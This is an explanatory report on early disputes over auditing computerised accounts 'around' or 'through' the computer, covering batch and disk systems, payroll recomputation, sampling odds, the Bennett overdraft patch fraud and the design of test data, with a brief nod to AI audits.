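# Auditing Around and Through the Computer: The Early Dispute and Its Parallel in AI Audits

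## What does an auditor check, and what did the computer change?

An auditor checking an organisation's computerised accounts can examine the computer program, which accountants call "auditing through the computer", or leave it alone, which they call "auditing around the computer". Accountants argued over the two methods from the 1950s to the 1970s, while their clients moved payrolls, stock records and customer accounts from paper to electronic data processing (EDP), as keeping business records by computer was then called. People who audit AI systems now face a choice that looks similar, between testing a system's behaviour and examining its internals.

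### The audit and its two halves

An outside auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on them. The US General Accounting Office's *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1971), a study aid, sets out the American rules of the time. The opinion covers whether the statements fairly present the company's financial position and results, and whether they follow generally accepted accounting principles, applied in the same way as the year before. Management remains responsible for the accounts. The ordinary examination is not designed primarily to detect embezzlement, though it may do so, and auditors are responsible for missing a fraud only if they missed it because they ignored professional standards. Cost limits how much an auditor can examine, so the evidence behind an opinion is generally "persuasive rather than convincing".

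Many organisations also employ internal auditors. Brink (1978), in *Internal Auditing*, argued that their job differs from the outside auditor's in more than who pays the salary. The outside auditor's opinion serves creditors, investors and government as well as the company. The internal auditor serves only the organisation, reviews its operations for efficiency and profit as well as its books, and is less independent because the organisation is the employer. Both auditors depend on internal control, the accountants' term for an organisation's own arrangements for protecting its assets and preventing and catching errors and fraud in its records.

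In the first half of an audit, the auditor studies the client's internal controls. In the second half, the auditor tests the records themselves, for instance by writing to customers to confirm what they owe. Professional standards require the auditor to decide how much testing the records need based on the study of controls, so a company with careful billing controls can expect its auditor to check fewer invoices.

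*Auditing & EDP* (Davis 1968), this report's main American handbook on the subject, further divides the study of controls into two steps. The auditor first learns how the system is supposed to work, from interviews, charts and questionnaires, and then gathers evidence of how it does work. Most of the trouble with computers arose at the second step. A program may check an invoice without leaving any mark on paper, where a clerk would have left initials.

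### One sale on paper

Suppose a wholesaler ships $200 of goods to a customer who already owes $500. One clerk prices the order and writes an invoice. Another enters the invoice in the sales journal, a list of sales by date. A third posts the $200 to the customer's page in the ledger, which now shows the old balance of $500, the new charge and the new balance of $700. At the end of the month, the journal's total goes to the general ledger, and from there into the figure for accounts receivable in the financial statements.

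These documents make up the audit trail, which lets an auditor follow a sale forward from the invoice to the total or back from the total to the invoice. Despite the name, management uses the trail far more often than the auditor does, as the accounting firm Price Waterhouse pointed out in *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, a survey IBM commissioned for users of its early disk machines. Somebody has to look up the records when a customer disputes a bill or a division manager wants to know what went into the entertainment account. That everyday need did much to preserve the trail once computers arrived.

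The paper system also divides the work among several people. Haskins & Sells' *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems* (1965), another accounting firm's manual, recommends that different people operate the business, have custody of its assets and keep its accounts. A storekeeper who steals goods then has no access to the ledger they would need to falsify to hide the loss. Clerks within the accounts office also check one another. If the receivables clerk and the clerk who analyses sales both work from the same invoices, their totals should agree. Auditors could watch this work and read any record by opening a book.

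### Computers in the accounts office

Davis dates the first commercially available computer to 1951 and the first business installation to 1954. Both dates refer to the UNIVAC I. The Census Bureau signed its contract for the machine on March 31, 1951, according to the bureau's *UNIVAC I*. The Computer History Museum's *Making UNIVAC a Business* reports that General Electric became the first commercial customer in 1954. The company wanted the machine for payroll, budget analysis and inventory at its appliance division, but did not have it fully working until 1956. These dates are for the United States. In Britain, the catering company Lyons was running a business application on its own computer by 1951, according to the University of Warwick.

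The number of computers in the United States then grew from about 1,250 in early 1958 to about 70,000 by 1970. These figures are rough. Davis noted that counts in the period varied by about 20%, depending on how the counter treated small computer-like equipment. The Diebold Group's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) counted more than 14,000 installations of American-made machines at the end of 1961 because it included limited-purpose machines. The age of the machines mattered to auditors as much as their number. Over half of the computers in place in mid-1967 were less than three years old, and Davis thought many accountants were only then beginning to feel the effects.

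Most early business systems kept their files on magnetic tape or punched cards and worked in batches. In such a system the wholesaler's customer ledger becomes a master file, a reel of tape with one record per customer in order of customer number. The $200 sale now goes through with the rest of the day's invoices:

1. A clerk adds up the invoices, say $3,000 in all, and writes the sum down as a control total.
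2. A keypunch operator copies each invoice onto a card, and someone verifies the punching.
3. An editing run tests the transactions and prints an error listing of any that it rejects.
4. A sorting run puts the accepted transactions in the order of the master file.
5. An updating run reads the old master file alongside the transactions, adds $200 to the customer's $500, and writes a record of $700 onto a new reel.

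If the old master file added up to $80,000 and the computer rejected nothing, the control total means that the new one must add up to $83,000. A lost card or a batch run twice would change that figure, but charging the $200 to the wrong customer would not. Installations therefore also used "hash totals", which are sums of numbers that nobody would normally add together. The sum of all the customer numbers in a batch, for example, means nothing in itself, but it changes if an operator mispunches one of them.

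Much of the paper trail survives this treatment. The invoice still exists, although it is not used in processing after punching and may be filed by batch. The old reel survives too, because updating a tape creates a new one and leaves the old one unchanged. Installations usually kept three generations, called son, father and grandfather, along with the transactions that linked them, so that they could rebuild a damaged file.

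The journal and the ledger page are more likely to disappear. A computer can accumulate the day's sales without printing a list of them. Haskins & Sells observed that companies were tempted to drop the list because printing it took machine time and cost money. Most printed it anyway, needed or not, because they were reluctant to lose the ability to look things up. The master record may hold only the $700. To find out how the customer came to owe that sum, someone has to search each day's transaction listings, if the company has printed them.

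The computer also took over checks that people used to make, often without thinking of them as checks. Davis gives the example of a clerk pricing a shipment who cannot find the item on the price list. Even the most junior clerk will stop and ask. A program will stop only if the programmer foresaw the case and wrote an instruction for it; otherwise the company may ship the goods and bill the customer $0. Programmers could include many such tests. Price Waterhouse described a limit check that stops any invoice above a set amount, such as $1,000, unless someone has specially authorised it. Davis thought that in most instances the machine could check more thoroughly than people had. But the auditor now had to find out whether a given check existed and worked by examining a program that few auditors could read, and Haskins & Sells found that the written descriptions meant to explain the program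 were usually sketchy.

The computer also weakened separation of duties, because a few people in the machine room now did the work of many clerks. Davis recommended separating four jobs within the computer department where possible: designing the system, programming, running the machine, and checking the totals. Small companies could combine the first two, but a person who both wrote programs and ran them had a dangerous amount of power. At a firm that did a bank's data processing, a programmer who sometimes stood in as operator patched the program to skip his own account when it listed overdrafts, and then overdrew the account. The fraud came to light only because the computer broke down and staff had to prepare the report by hand.

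### The same sale on disk

Disk storage changed more. The IBM 305 RAMAC, the machine in the Price Waterhouse survey, held five million characters on magnetic disks and could go straight to any record, so it didn't have to wait for a batch or sort anything. The survey follows a single order through the system, and the wholesaler's sale would go like this.

An operator punches the order onto a card and feeds it in. The computer finds the customer's record, with its address, credit limit and $500 balance, and starts printing the invoice. It then looks up the item in the stock file, confirms that there is enough on hand, takes the price from the same record and works out the $200 charge. It reduces the stock figure, and if the remainder is below the reorder point, it punches a card to order more. Finally, it adds the $200 to the $500 and subtracts the credit limit. With a limit of $1,000, the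 answer is minus $300, so the sale goes through and the computer writes $700 into the customer's record. If the answer had been positive, the computer would have left the balance alone and marked the invoice for the credit department.

One uninterrupted operation has now done the work of the billing clerk, the stock clerk, the receivables clerk and, in routine cases, the credit department, so there are no separate totals to check against each other. The only visible record the system has to produce is the customer's invoice. The previous balance of $500 is also gone, because writing a new balance to a disk erases the old one, and there is no earlier father or grandfather tape unless somebody deliberately makes a copy. The order documents may sit in a drawer in whatever sequence they arrived.

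Price Waterhouse suggested several fixes. The most direct was to punch a card for every transaction and file the cards by account, which gave an excellent trail but slowed the machine down. Another was to keep file copies of documents that the system printed anyway, such as invoices. The firm also advised keeping a dated record of price changes. Without one, an auditor who recalculated the $200 some months later would use the wrong price and could not tell whether the program had calculated the amount correctly.

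American tax rules also gave companies a strong reason to preserve the records on which a conventional audit relies. In February 1964 the Internal Revenue Service issued Revenue Procedure 64-12, which Davis reprints in full. Its guidelines were for taxpayers who kept records by computer and did not tell auditors how to work. A company had to write out its general ledger, with references to sources, for each tax reporting period. It had to be able to produce the invoices and vouchers behind its summary figures, and to trace any transaction back to its source or forward to a final total. It did not have to print transactions as they were processed if the system could reconstruct them later. The guidelines also called for adequate storage of tapes and documents, and for a description of the computer system, including its procedures, its controls and the dates of important changes.

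In 1968 Davis reported that changes in the audit trail had come slowly and that writers had often exaggerated them. Most systems still printed enough records for auditors to work in a fairly conventional way, though this did not settle whether they should.

### Around, through, and audit software

Davis, who wrote the handbook with a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, avoided the terms "around" and "through" because they misled people. "Around" seemed to let the auditor ignore the computer, but in Davis's view even an auditor who never used the computer had to study the controls surrounding it. The terms were still common in the literature, and they do describe a real difference in what the auditor tests.

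Auditing around the computer means checking computer-kept accounts by comparing source documents with printed output, without testing the program. For the $200 sale, the auditor would add the invoice amount to the customer's earlier balance and check that the printout shows the total, $700.

Auditing through the computer means testing or reading the client's program and the controls built into it. The auditor might run test data, which are made-up transactions with known correct results, to see whether the program holds back an order that exceeds the credit limit. The auditor might also read the program instructions that check orders against that limit.

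Audit software consists of the auditor's own programs for reading and analysing the client's files, such as by adding up balances, picking out accounts for confirmation, or comparing one file with another. It belongs to the half of the audit that tests the records, and using it is different from working through the computer, although the two are easy to confuse. An auditor could use it to list every customer whose balance exceeds the credit limit and still not know whether the client's program had failed to check the limit or the credit department had approved the sales.

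## How does auditing around the computer work?

An auditor who works around the computer treats the client's program as a black box and infers what it did from its inputs and outputs. In his chapter on auditing "without using the computer", Davis drew the program as a box marked "processing" between a known input and a known output. If a time sheet for 40 hours goes in and a paycheck for the right amount comes out, the program presumably multiplied the hours by the right rate and took off the right deductions.

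### The procedure

Davis's version of the method covers both halves of an audit and comes down to six steps:

1. Review the system and its controls. The auditor interviews the data processing staff, fills in a questionnaire, and follows each important application, such as payroll, through every department that handles it, including those that work by hand.
2. Trace a sample of items in both directions. Going from a printed report back to the source documents shows whether the reported amounts have any support. Going from the documents forward to the report shows whether anything dropped out on the way.
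3. Recompute the sampled items by hand.
4. Check the control totals. The auditor compares the totals that clerks prepared before processing with the computer's own, adds up the printed reports, and agrees the results with the general ledger.
5. Read the error listings.
6. Confirm balances with people outside the company, such as customers.

Davis gave few instructions for the tests themselves because they were essentially the same as for accounts kept by hand. The main difference was in planning. A computer system may keep some details only briefly or never print them, so the auditor has to ask the company well in advance to save or print whatever the tests will need. Davis also suggested asking for an extra copy of the closing balances to mark up during the audit.

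### A payroll in five runs

Davis's Case Study A is a payroll system that keeps its files on magnetic tape. The first five of its eleven runs calculate the pay and print the checks. Suppose employee 2417 worked 44 hours in a week of 1968 at $3.00 an hour, with time and a half over 40 hours. Before the time sheets go for punching, a clerk counts them and totals the hours on an adding machine. Say there are 25 sheets and 1,030 hours.

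Run 1 copies the punched cards onto tape. The computer also makes its own count and total of the hours, and compares them with the clerk's. It prints a list of all the transactions and a report of any batch that does not balance. If the keypunch operator had entered 54 hours for employee 2417, the computer would arrive at 1,040 hours instead of 1,030, and a clerk would have to find the mistake. The auditor traces the printed totals to the company's reconciliation sheet to check that somebody does this work. The auditor can also inspect the cards, since a card that has passed a second keying carries a notch.

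Run 2 sorts the records by department and employee number. It prints no report in Davis's flowchart, so the auditor has nothing to read. The control totals are carried with the batch as a safeguard, since a record lost in sorting would change the count in the next run.

Run 3 looks for missing or invalid data and for duplicate records, checks the totals again, and prints an error and control report. If the run rejects an employee's record, the company writes that week's paycheck by hand and enters the correction with the next payroll. The auditor reads the report to see what the program rejected and why, and checks that somebody corrected each item.

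Run 4 takes each employee's rate and deductions from the master file, calculates gross and net pay, and writes a new master file with updated totals for the year. It also prints the payroll register, which lists each employee's hours, deductions, gross pay and net pay. Employees with no master record appear as errors at the end. The register is the auditor's main working document. Davis recommended choosing employees from every class that needs a different calculation, such as hourly, salaried and commission staff, and recomputing their pay.

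Here is that calculation for employee 2417. The social security tax rate is the one the Social Security Administration lists for employees in 1968, and the other deductions are invented.

| Item | What the auditor consults | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | Approved time sheet, wage authorization | 40 × $3.00 | $120.00 |
| Overtime pay | Approved time sheet, union contract | 4 × $4.50 | $18.00 |
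| Gross pay | | $120.00 + $18.00 | $138.00 |
| Social security tax | Tax rate of 4.4% | $138.00 × 0.044 | $6.07 |
| Income tax | Employee's tax form, withholding table | From the table | $17.00 |
| Union dues | Signed authorization | Fixed sum | $2.00 |
| Savings bond | Signed authorization | Fixed sum | $5.00 |
| Net pay | | $138.00 − $30.07 | $107.93 |

If the register shows $107.93, the program calculated this employee's pay correctly. If it shows gross pay of $132.00, the auditor has evidence that the program pays overtime at the ordinary rate, because 44 hours at that rate come to $132.00. The test covers only the rules that apply to this employee. In 1968, for instance, social security tax stopped once a worker had earned $7,800 in the year. Employee 2417 would not earn that much even by working 44 hours every week, so an auditor would have to sample a better-paid employee to check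 the cut-off.

Run 5 prints the checks and earnings statements, and a copy of the statements serves as a check register. The auditor compares the total of the payroll register with the total of the checks drawn. After employees cash their checks, the auditor also compares each check's number, date, payee and amount with the register.

A payroll can be calculated correctly and still include someone who has left the company, so the auditor compares names and pay rates with the personnel department's records. A later run prints a list of every change to the master file, which the auditor can check against the department's list of people who have left. The auditor also checks that the company sent the taxes and union dues it withheld to the bodies entitled to them.

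Professional guidance still included these tests in the following decade. *Audits of service-center-produced records* (1980), a reprint of a guide the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) first issued in 1974, works through a very similar payroll for a group of grocery stores. The stores sent their time cards to an outside computer center, but the auditor's tests were almost the same as in Davis's case.

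### Error listings as evidence

Manual systems had no direct counterpart to the error listing, so an auditor would have had to piece together similar information from correcting entries in the books. The listing is also the closest an auditor working around the computer gets to seeing the program's built-in checks at work.

Suppose the company says that its payroll program rejects any record with more than 80 hours in a week. If the error listing shows that the program rejected a record for 94 hours, the check exists and worked at least once. If the auditor traces the sample and finds that the company paid someone for 94 hours when the time sheet said 49, and the listings contain no rejections for excessive hours, the check is probably missing. If no record ever showed more than 80 hours, the auditor cannot tell whether the check exists. Davis therefore wrote only that the error reports give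 "some evidence" that such controls operate. He expected the auditor to rely on other controls, such as batch totals, to catch many of the errors that a missing check would let through.

In their 1977 article *A Simultaneous-Parallel Approach To Testing Computerized Systems*, Lainhart and Snyder argued that an auditor working around the computer could not find out why the system had rejected a transaction or what happened to it afterwards. They were auditors at the US General Accounting Office, writing in its staff journal. Their criticism is true of an auditor who only matches input documents with output reports, but Davis's auditor could usually answer both questions if the company kept its listings properly. In Davis's second case study, on customer accounts, the reports show the rejected items, and a control clerk is supposed to note on them the correction and when the transaction went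 back into the system.

### Asking the customer

The second case, Case Study B, also shows how auditors obtained evidence from outside the company. The computer prints an aged trial balance, a list of what each customer owes and for how long. The auditor picks a sample of customers and writes to them. A positive confirmation asks the customer to reply whether or not the balance is right, and a negative one asks for a reply only if it is wrong. If the computer shows that a customer owes $700 and the customer agrees, the auditor has evidence that does not depend on the program.

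Even this simple test needed planning. The master file held codes for disputed accounts and customer type, but the printed list showed neither, so the auditor had to ask for a special printout before the confirmation date. If the auditor was using negative confirmations, the company also had to pull the chosen customers' monthly statements from the ordinary mailing so that the confirmations could go out with them.

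When a customer disagrees or does not answer, the auditor goes back to the printouts. A later register of cash received may show that the customer has since paid. The error reports may show why a payment took so long to reach the account, or list a payment that the program rejected and nobody corrected.

### The case for leaving the program alone

Davis did not set out a formal argument for the method, but his chapter supplies the premises of one:

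1. The processing is simple enough for an auditor to work out by hand what the result should be.
2. Every important step leaves a record that a person can read.
3. Management needs those records anyway, so the audit adds little to the cost of producing them.
4. Some of the evidence comes from sources that do not depend on the program.

If all four hold, an auditor can collect enough evidence about the accounts without testing the program, and will probably spend less doing so. How often they held depended on the kind of system.

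Simple processing was common in 1968. Many companies had moved their punched-card or manual procedures onto a computer with little change, even when the machine could have worked more efficiently in some other way. Auditing around the computer best suited batch systems, in which clerks recorded transactions by hand and the computer printed something at most stages. Davis named three complications that could undermine the method, including volume and integration. Tracing by hand becomes difficult when there are many transactions of many types. In an integrated system, such as the disk system described earlier, a single transaction updates several files at once with no printout in between, so an auditor may need to understand the program just to know everything the transaction changed.

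The remaining complication was summarized output, which leaves no readable record of the individual items. Davis described an insurance company whose computer calculates the unearned premium on every policy each month but prints only the total. An auditor checking one policy has no printed figure to compare it with, and recalculating the total by hand may not be feasible.

Whether management needs the records depends on how the business answers questions. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), the summary of an accounting firm's manual, denied that there was such a thing as an audit trail, only a "management trail". But a company that printed only exceptions and looked up everything else on the machine would no longer routinely produce the printouts the auditor needs.

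Outside evidence is useful only where an outsider knows the answer. A customer knows what he owes, and an auditor can count the stock in a warehouse, but nobody outside the insurance company could confirm its total of unearned premiums. A correct balance is also little evidence that the controls work. A customer can confirm that he owes $700 without knowing whether the program would have stopped him from owing more than $1,000.

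None of these conditions was absolute. Davis thought auditors could usually apply the method even to quite complicated systems, although another method might then work better.

### What it cost

Auditors who worked around the computer used skills they already had. Touche Ross said this kept the method's cost low and that everybody could understand the results. The firm also considered this a drawback, because staff who never worked with computers would not be ready for the more complex audits to come.

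Davis gave figures from two audits, which show that using the computer could take more time than it was worth. Both compare audit software with work done by hand, so they do not show how much work it would have taken to test the client's program. At a medium-sized manufacturer, the auditors wrote programs to review the customer accounts, analyze them by age and choose which ones to confirm. This took 150 hours in each of the first two years, compared with about 50 when they had done it by hand. The company had 6,000 accounts, but a small number of customers owed most of the money, and 50 to 75 confirmations were enough to verify 80% to 90% of the total. Reading the other accounts by computer added little, and Davis doubted that the programs would ever take less time than the old method.

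The other audit involved simple but tedious checks on the prices and arithmetic of an 11,000-item inventory. The auditors had needed 110 hours to do these checks by hand, usually on a sample. With their own programs, they checked every item in 100 hours, including the time spent writing them, and they expected to need only 10 hours a year after that. Hand work therefore took the least time when a few large items made up most of the value, but the computer soon saved time when the same test had to cover thousands of items.

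### Careful and careless versions

In Davis's careful version, the auditor reviews the audit trail and the controls over input, output, processing, programs, and files. The auditor also looks at who does which job in the computer department.

In one of his examples, a former timekeeper who both wrote programs and ran the machine altered payroll data in his own favor without changing the payroll control totals. An auditor who only compared totals would have found that they agreed. A review of the department would at least have shown that he held two jobs that ought to be separate, and the auditor could then have tested more of the payroll, starting with the timekeeper's own pay.

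The careless version of auditing around the computer leaves all of this out. EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter on data processing, complained that internal auditors too often thought their responsibilities lay with paper records, and so tended to audit around the computer. Lainhart and Snyder also described the careless version, in which auditors match inputs with outputs without the review of controls that Davis included. They called auditing around the computer probably the cheapest, easiest and most widely used approach, but the least effective.

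The careful version also had critics. Joseph DiGiorgio, a member of the committee that wrote the AICPA's guide, agreed to the guide's publication only with a written qualification. He feared that auditors would rely too heavily on a program's controls after output tests that were not thorough enough to show that the important parts of the program worked as intended. Where testing the controls was impractical, he wanted the auditor's sample to exercise every significant decision rule in the program. For the payroll, the sample would have to include employees with overtime, employees who had passed the $7,800 limit, and cases for each of the other significant rules. To choose such a sample, however, the auditor would first have to find out what rules the program contained.

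## What can matching inputs to outputs fail to reveal?

An auditor who does not know which rules a program contains can pick transactions at random and hope that some expose its faults. The chance of finding a fault depends on how many transactions it affects.

### The odds of a clean sample

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all transactions. A randomly chosen transaction is unaffected with probability 1 − p, so a random sample of n transactions misses the fault with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and the auditor checks 60 transactions, the chance of missing the fault is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

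| Share of transactions affected | Chance that 60 items miss the fault | Items needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an approximate upper limit on the fault rate when a sample comes out clean. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If more than 3/n of the transactions were faulty, a sample of n would come out clean less than about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 60 items can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/60, or 5%, but cannot claim a much lower rate with the same confidence. In a payroll of 1,000 employees, a 5% rate would mean 50 wrong paychecks a week.

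*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, uses the same numbers in an example. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If there are two or more failures in the 60, the auditor may have to conclude that the risk is too high.

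Auditors in the 1960s were still getting used to this kind of reasoning. According to the AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), many audits before the twentieth century had covered every transaction, and auditors turned to selected tests as companies grew. When several accountants planned the same case-study audit for a 1955 publication, the amounts they thought it necessary to sample followed no clear pattern. The profession issued its first pronouncement on statistical sampling in 1962, permitting its use. In 1968, the same year as Davis's handbook, the AICPA published *Auditor's Approach to Statistical Sampling, Volume 4. Discovery Sampling*. Discovery sampling means choosing a sample large enough to turn up at least one example of a rare fault.

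An auditor who knows something about the program can do much better than these odds. Davis pointed out that test data needs only one transaction of each type, because a program handles every transaction of a given type the same way. The same reasoning applies to real transactions. Suppose a payroll program fails to stop social security tax at the $7,800 limit, and 10 of the 1,000 employees have passed it. A random sample of 60 will miss all 10 more than half the time, but checking any one of them will expose the fault.

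The odds can also be worse than those calculated from the formula, which applies only if the auditor samples from the whole period and recognises an error when looking at one. A sample of March paychecks, for example, will not show a change that a programmer made in October.

### One account in 20,000

The bank programmer mentioned earlier, who patched a program to leave his own overdrafts off its report, was almost certainly Milo Arthur Bennett. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, a consulting firm's blog on the history of data security, Bennett worked for the contractor that installed and managed a new checking-account system at the National City Bank of Minneapolis. He was $334 short and told himself he would replace the money before anyone noticed. By September 1966, when the computer failure exposed the overdrafts, they had reached $1,357. Bennett confessed, reportedly repaid the bank,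 and received a suspended sentence.

Porter told the same story in a 1974 newspaper article, *Criminals con the computer*, without naming the programmer, and added that the patch had run for three months. Porter had served on the task force that prepared Davis's handbook.

Suppose the bank had 20,000 accounts and an auditor picked 200 of them at random. The sample would include Bennett's account 1% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to pick 19,000. If all 200 were clean, the auditor could put an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the share of bad accounts, so as many as 300 could still be bad.

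Even with Bennett's account in the sample, the auditor could easily have missed the fraud. The patch did not falsify his balance, so an auditor who recomputed it would have found it correct. As BRG observed, the overdraft was visible in the account's balance each day, but the bank seems to have checked only its lists of exceptions. To catch Bennett, the auditor had to choose a day when the account was overdrawn and then notice that the account was missing from the list of exceptions.

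An auditor could still have caught him without reading the program, by checking that every overdrawn account in the full list of balances appeared on the report. By hand, that meant repeating the computer's work on 20,000 accounts, though audit software could have done it quickly. The sample was a bigger obstacle in this case than the closed program. Reading the program might not have helped much, since Porter thought even a trained specialist would find such a patch very difficult to detect.

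Porter reported that Donn Parker of the Stanford Research Institute had studied the recorded cases of computer crime and concluded that nearly all were discovered by chance, and hardly any through normal security precautions and accounting controls. Parker's conclusion doesn't show how well auditing around the computer worked, because it covered accounting controls of every kind. Frauds that controls stopped early may also never have been recorded.

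### Which end to start from

If the auditor had started from the overdraft report and traced each account back to its balance, everything would have agreed, because the customers on the report really were overdrawn. The check would have missed the overdrawn customer who was not on the report.

The same thing happens with any omission. Suppose the wholesaler ships 1,000 orders and the program drops ten of them, so the sales register lists 990. An auditor who traces entries from the register back to the shipping documents will find support for all of them. Even checking all 990 will not reveal the omission, because the dropped orders are not among them, so p in the formula is zero. If the auditor instead starts from the 1,000 shipping documents, p is 1%, and a sample of 299 gives at least a 95% chance of finding a dropped order.

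Tracing from source to report has the opposite weakness. If someone invents a sale, there may be no shipping document to start from, and the auditor will find the false entry only by working back from the register. Davis's procedure therefore included tracing in both directions.

The auditor also has to start from a source that would include the missing items. To look for purchases that a company has left out of its accounts payable, for example, the PCAOB suggests starting from the company's later payments. In a fraud at the Morgan Guaranty Trust Company that Porter also described, a clerk and an accomplice had the computer issue dividend checks in the names of former shareholders and then erase all record of them. An auditor who started from the bank's dividend records would have had nothing to trace, but the cashed checks could have led to the fraud.

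### Controls that never had to act

A missing control is harder to find than a missing transaction. A rejected transaction is evidence that a control exists, as with the payroll program's 80-hour check. But an empty error listing may mean only that the input contained no bad transactions, so, as Davis put it, "missing controls are not revealed."

Suppose five of the wholesaler's 10,000 orders in a year exceed the customer's credit limit, and the program doesn't check for this. All five go through, and the error listing stays empty. The auditor can discover the gap by finding one of these orders and noticing that the program should have stopped it, but a random sample of 60 orders will include at least one of the five only about 3% of the time. Auditors who worked through the computer had other ways to find faults. They discovered a payroll bug by running test data and a sales-tax error by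 reading a program.

Even a rejection shows only that the control worked on that transaction, on that day. The overdraft report at Bennett's bank could have listed other customers' overdrafts correctly every day, and an auditor could reasonably have taken it as proof that the program detected overdrafts, though it ignored Bennett's. Porter warned that a programmer could change controls stored in a computer so that they skipped selected transactions.

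### What totals and customers can catch

Defenders of working around the computer could rely on controls such as batch totals as well as the sample. Davis counted on these controls to make up for missing program checks. A batch total covers every transaction in the batch, so the sampling odds do not apply to it.

A total can expose an error, however, only if someone calculates it independently of the program. In Davis's customer accounts case, clerks work out by hand how much each batch should change what customers owe. If the program posts the wrong total, the figures will disagree. In the payroll case, the clerk totals only the hours, and the program produces the first pay total. If it pays overtime at the ordinary rate, its total and the paychecks will be too low by the same amount, so the figures will agree in the later runs.

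Confirmation brings in evidence from outside the company. GAO listed such evidence as generally more reliable than internal evidence, and American auditors had accepted confirming receivables as a standard procedure since 1939, where it was practical and reasonable. But auditors usually write to only some customers, so they can still miss errors in the other accounts. They also choose those customers from the company's own records, and the PCAOB warns that confirming recorded receivables "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables." A customer who is billed too little also has less reason to complain than one who is billed too much.

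| Fault | Batch totals | Confirmation by customers |
|---|---|---|
| The program loses an invoice after a clerk has totalled the batch | Catch it | May catch it, but the customer gains by staying silent |
| The program charges $200 to the wrong customer | Miss it | Likely to catch it if the overcharged customer is in the sample |
| The company ships goods and never prepares an invoice | Miss it | Unlikely to catch it |
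| The program has no credit check | Miss it | Misses it |
| The program leaves Bennett off the overdraft report | Miss it | Misses it, because his balance is correct |

Totals and confirmations therefore work best against wrong amounts in the accounts. They are much weaker against missing controls.

### How much error matters

The remaining reply is that an outside auditor does not have to find every fault. The audit opinion concerns material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who rely on the financial statements. GAO said that materiality and relative risk underlie all the auditing standards. Current PCAOB rules have auditors decide how much misstatement an account could contain, combined with errors elsewhere, before the statements became materially wrong. Auditors plan their samples around that amount.

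An auditor can concentrate on the items worth the most money. The AICPA gave the example of a company with $2 million of additions to its fixed assets. Five large additions make up $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the other $400,000. By examining all five large additions, the auditor covers 80% of the money. The auditor may leave the small ones untested if no plausible error in them could be material.

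Suppose the auditor samples the small items anyway, making 60 selections that give every dollar of the $400,000 the same chance of being picked, and finds no errors. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 5% of $400,000, or $20,000, on the amount by which the records overstate those items. That is only 1% of the $2 million. A sample of 60 can therefore miss many individual errors and still provide good evidence about the total.

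Materiality also explains why accounts can be sound even when a control is missing. A payment without a recorded approval may still have been proper, so the PCAOB expects misstatements to occur less often than control failures. If the wholesaler's program has no credit check, the sales it allows may still be genuine, and the customers may still pay.

The argument works well for small, scattered errors, but less well for omissions, since a missing sale has no recorded amount to mark it as large. It also fails for a small mistake that the program repeats everywhere. At the insurance company that printed only its total of unearned premiums, a formula whose results were 2% too low would make the total 2% too low, and the auditor would have no individual figures to check.

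Bennett's $1,357 overdraft was presumably immaterial to the bank's financial statements. But the patch would have hidden a much larger overdraft just as well, and under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than discovering an error does. The bank's internal auditors would have had even less reason to disregard the fraud, because their job included protecting the bank's money, whatever the amount.

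## How did auditors test a program with transactions of their own?

An auditor can test whether the wholesaler's program checks credit limits by adding an order that exceeds a customer's limit to the test data, without waiting for a customer to place one. Auditors also called the test data a "test deck" when it came on punched cards.

Davis thought the method was most likely to be useful when the program contained much of the company's internal control, the audit trail had gaps, or there were too many records to check by hand. For example, at the insurance company that printed only its total unearned premiums, an auditor could run a few invented policies through the program and compare its figures with hand calculations.

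The method tests only the program. A correct program will turn a false time sheet into a correctly calculated paycheck, so the auditor still has to examine the source documents. The tests also take computer time, and the auditor needs enough skill to prepare them. For reasons like these, Davis called the method's applicability "severely restricted".

### Designing the test

To test the wholesaler's program, the auditor might invent several customers who each owe $500 and have a credit limit of $1,000, and then enter one order for each.

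| Test order | Condition | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Ordinary sale | Accept; new balance $700 |
| $500 | Balance exactly at the limit | Accept; new balance $1,000 |
| $501 | Balance $1 over the limit | Hold for the credit department; balance stays at $500 |
| Letters in the amount field | Invalid data | Reject |
| Customer number that does not exist | No matching master record | Reject |

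The auditor works out the right-hand column before the run, because someone who looks at the printout first may accept a wrong answer that seems plausible. If the program held back the $500 order, for example, the auditor might think that reasonable, unless the working papers already showed that the program should accept it.

Davis listed eleven kinds of condition to cover. Besides those in the table, they include records out of sequence, quantities in the wrong unit (such as tons instead of pounds), fields with too many characters, and entries that contradict one another. To keep track of them, the auditor could draw a grid with the types of transaction along the top and the conditions down the side. The auditor could then spot gaps in the test from the empty squares and repetition from the crowded ones.

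Auditors could get test cases most quickly by borrowing the ones that the client's programmers had used. This also let them see whether the company tested its programs properly, and Davis expected them to find outdated tests and untested parts of the program. But if the programmers forgot a condition when writing the program, they could easily have left it out of their tests too. Davis therefore expected auditors to also study the company's documents and system requirements and add their own cases.

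Davis advised auditors to always watch the run, even though companies often scheduled it for the night shift. Auditors gave the test transactions distinctive names or codes to make them easy to find in the output, then compared the printout with the expected results. They had to show separately that the company had used the same program all year.

### Choosing the master records

A test order needs a customer record to act on, and a test time sheet needs an employee record. Davis described four ways to supply these records.

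| Master records | When the test runs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records in the current file | During regular processing | Tests the whole system under normal conditions | Someone must reverse every test entry and correct the reports |
| Fictitious records in the current file | During regular processing | Leaves real customers' and employees' records alone | Test amounts may still get into the reports |
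| An old file, or a copy of the current one | Separately | Uses real records without endangering the live file | Needs its own computer run, and a copy obtained in time |
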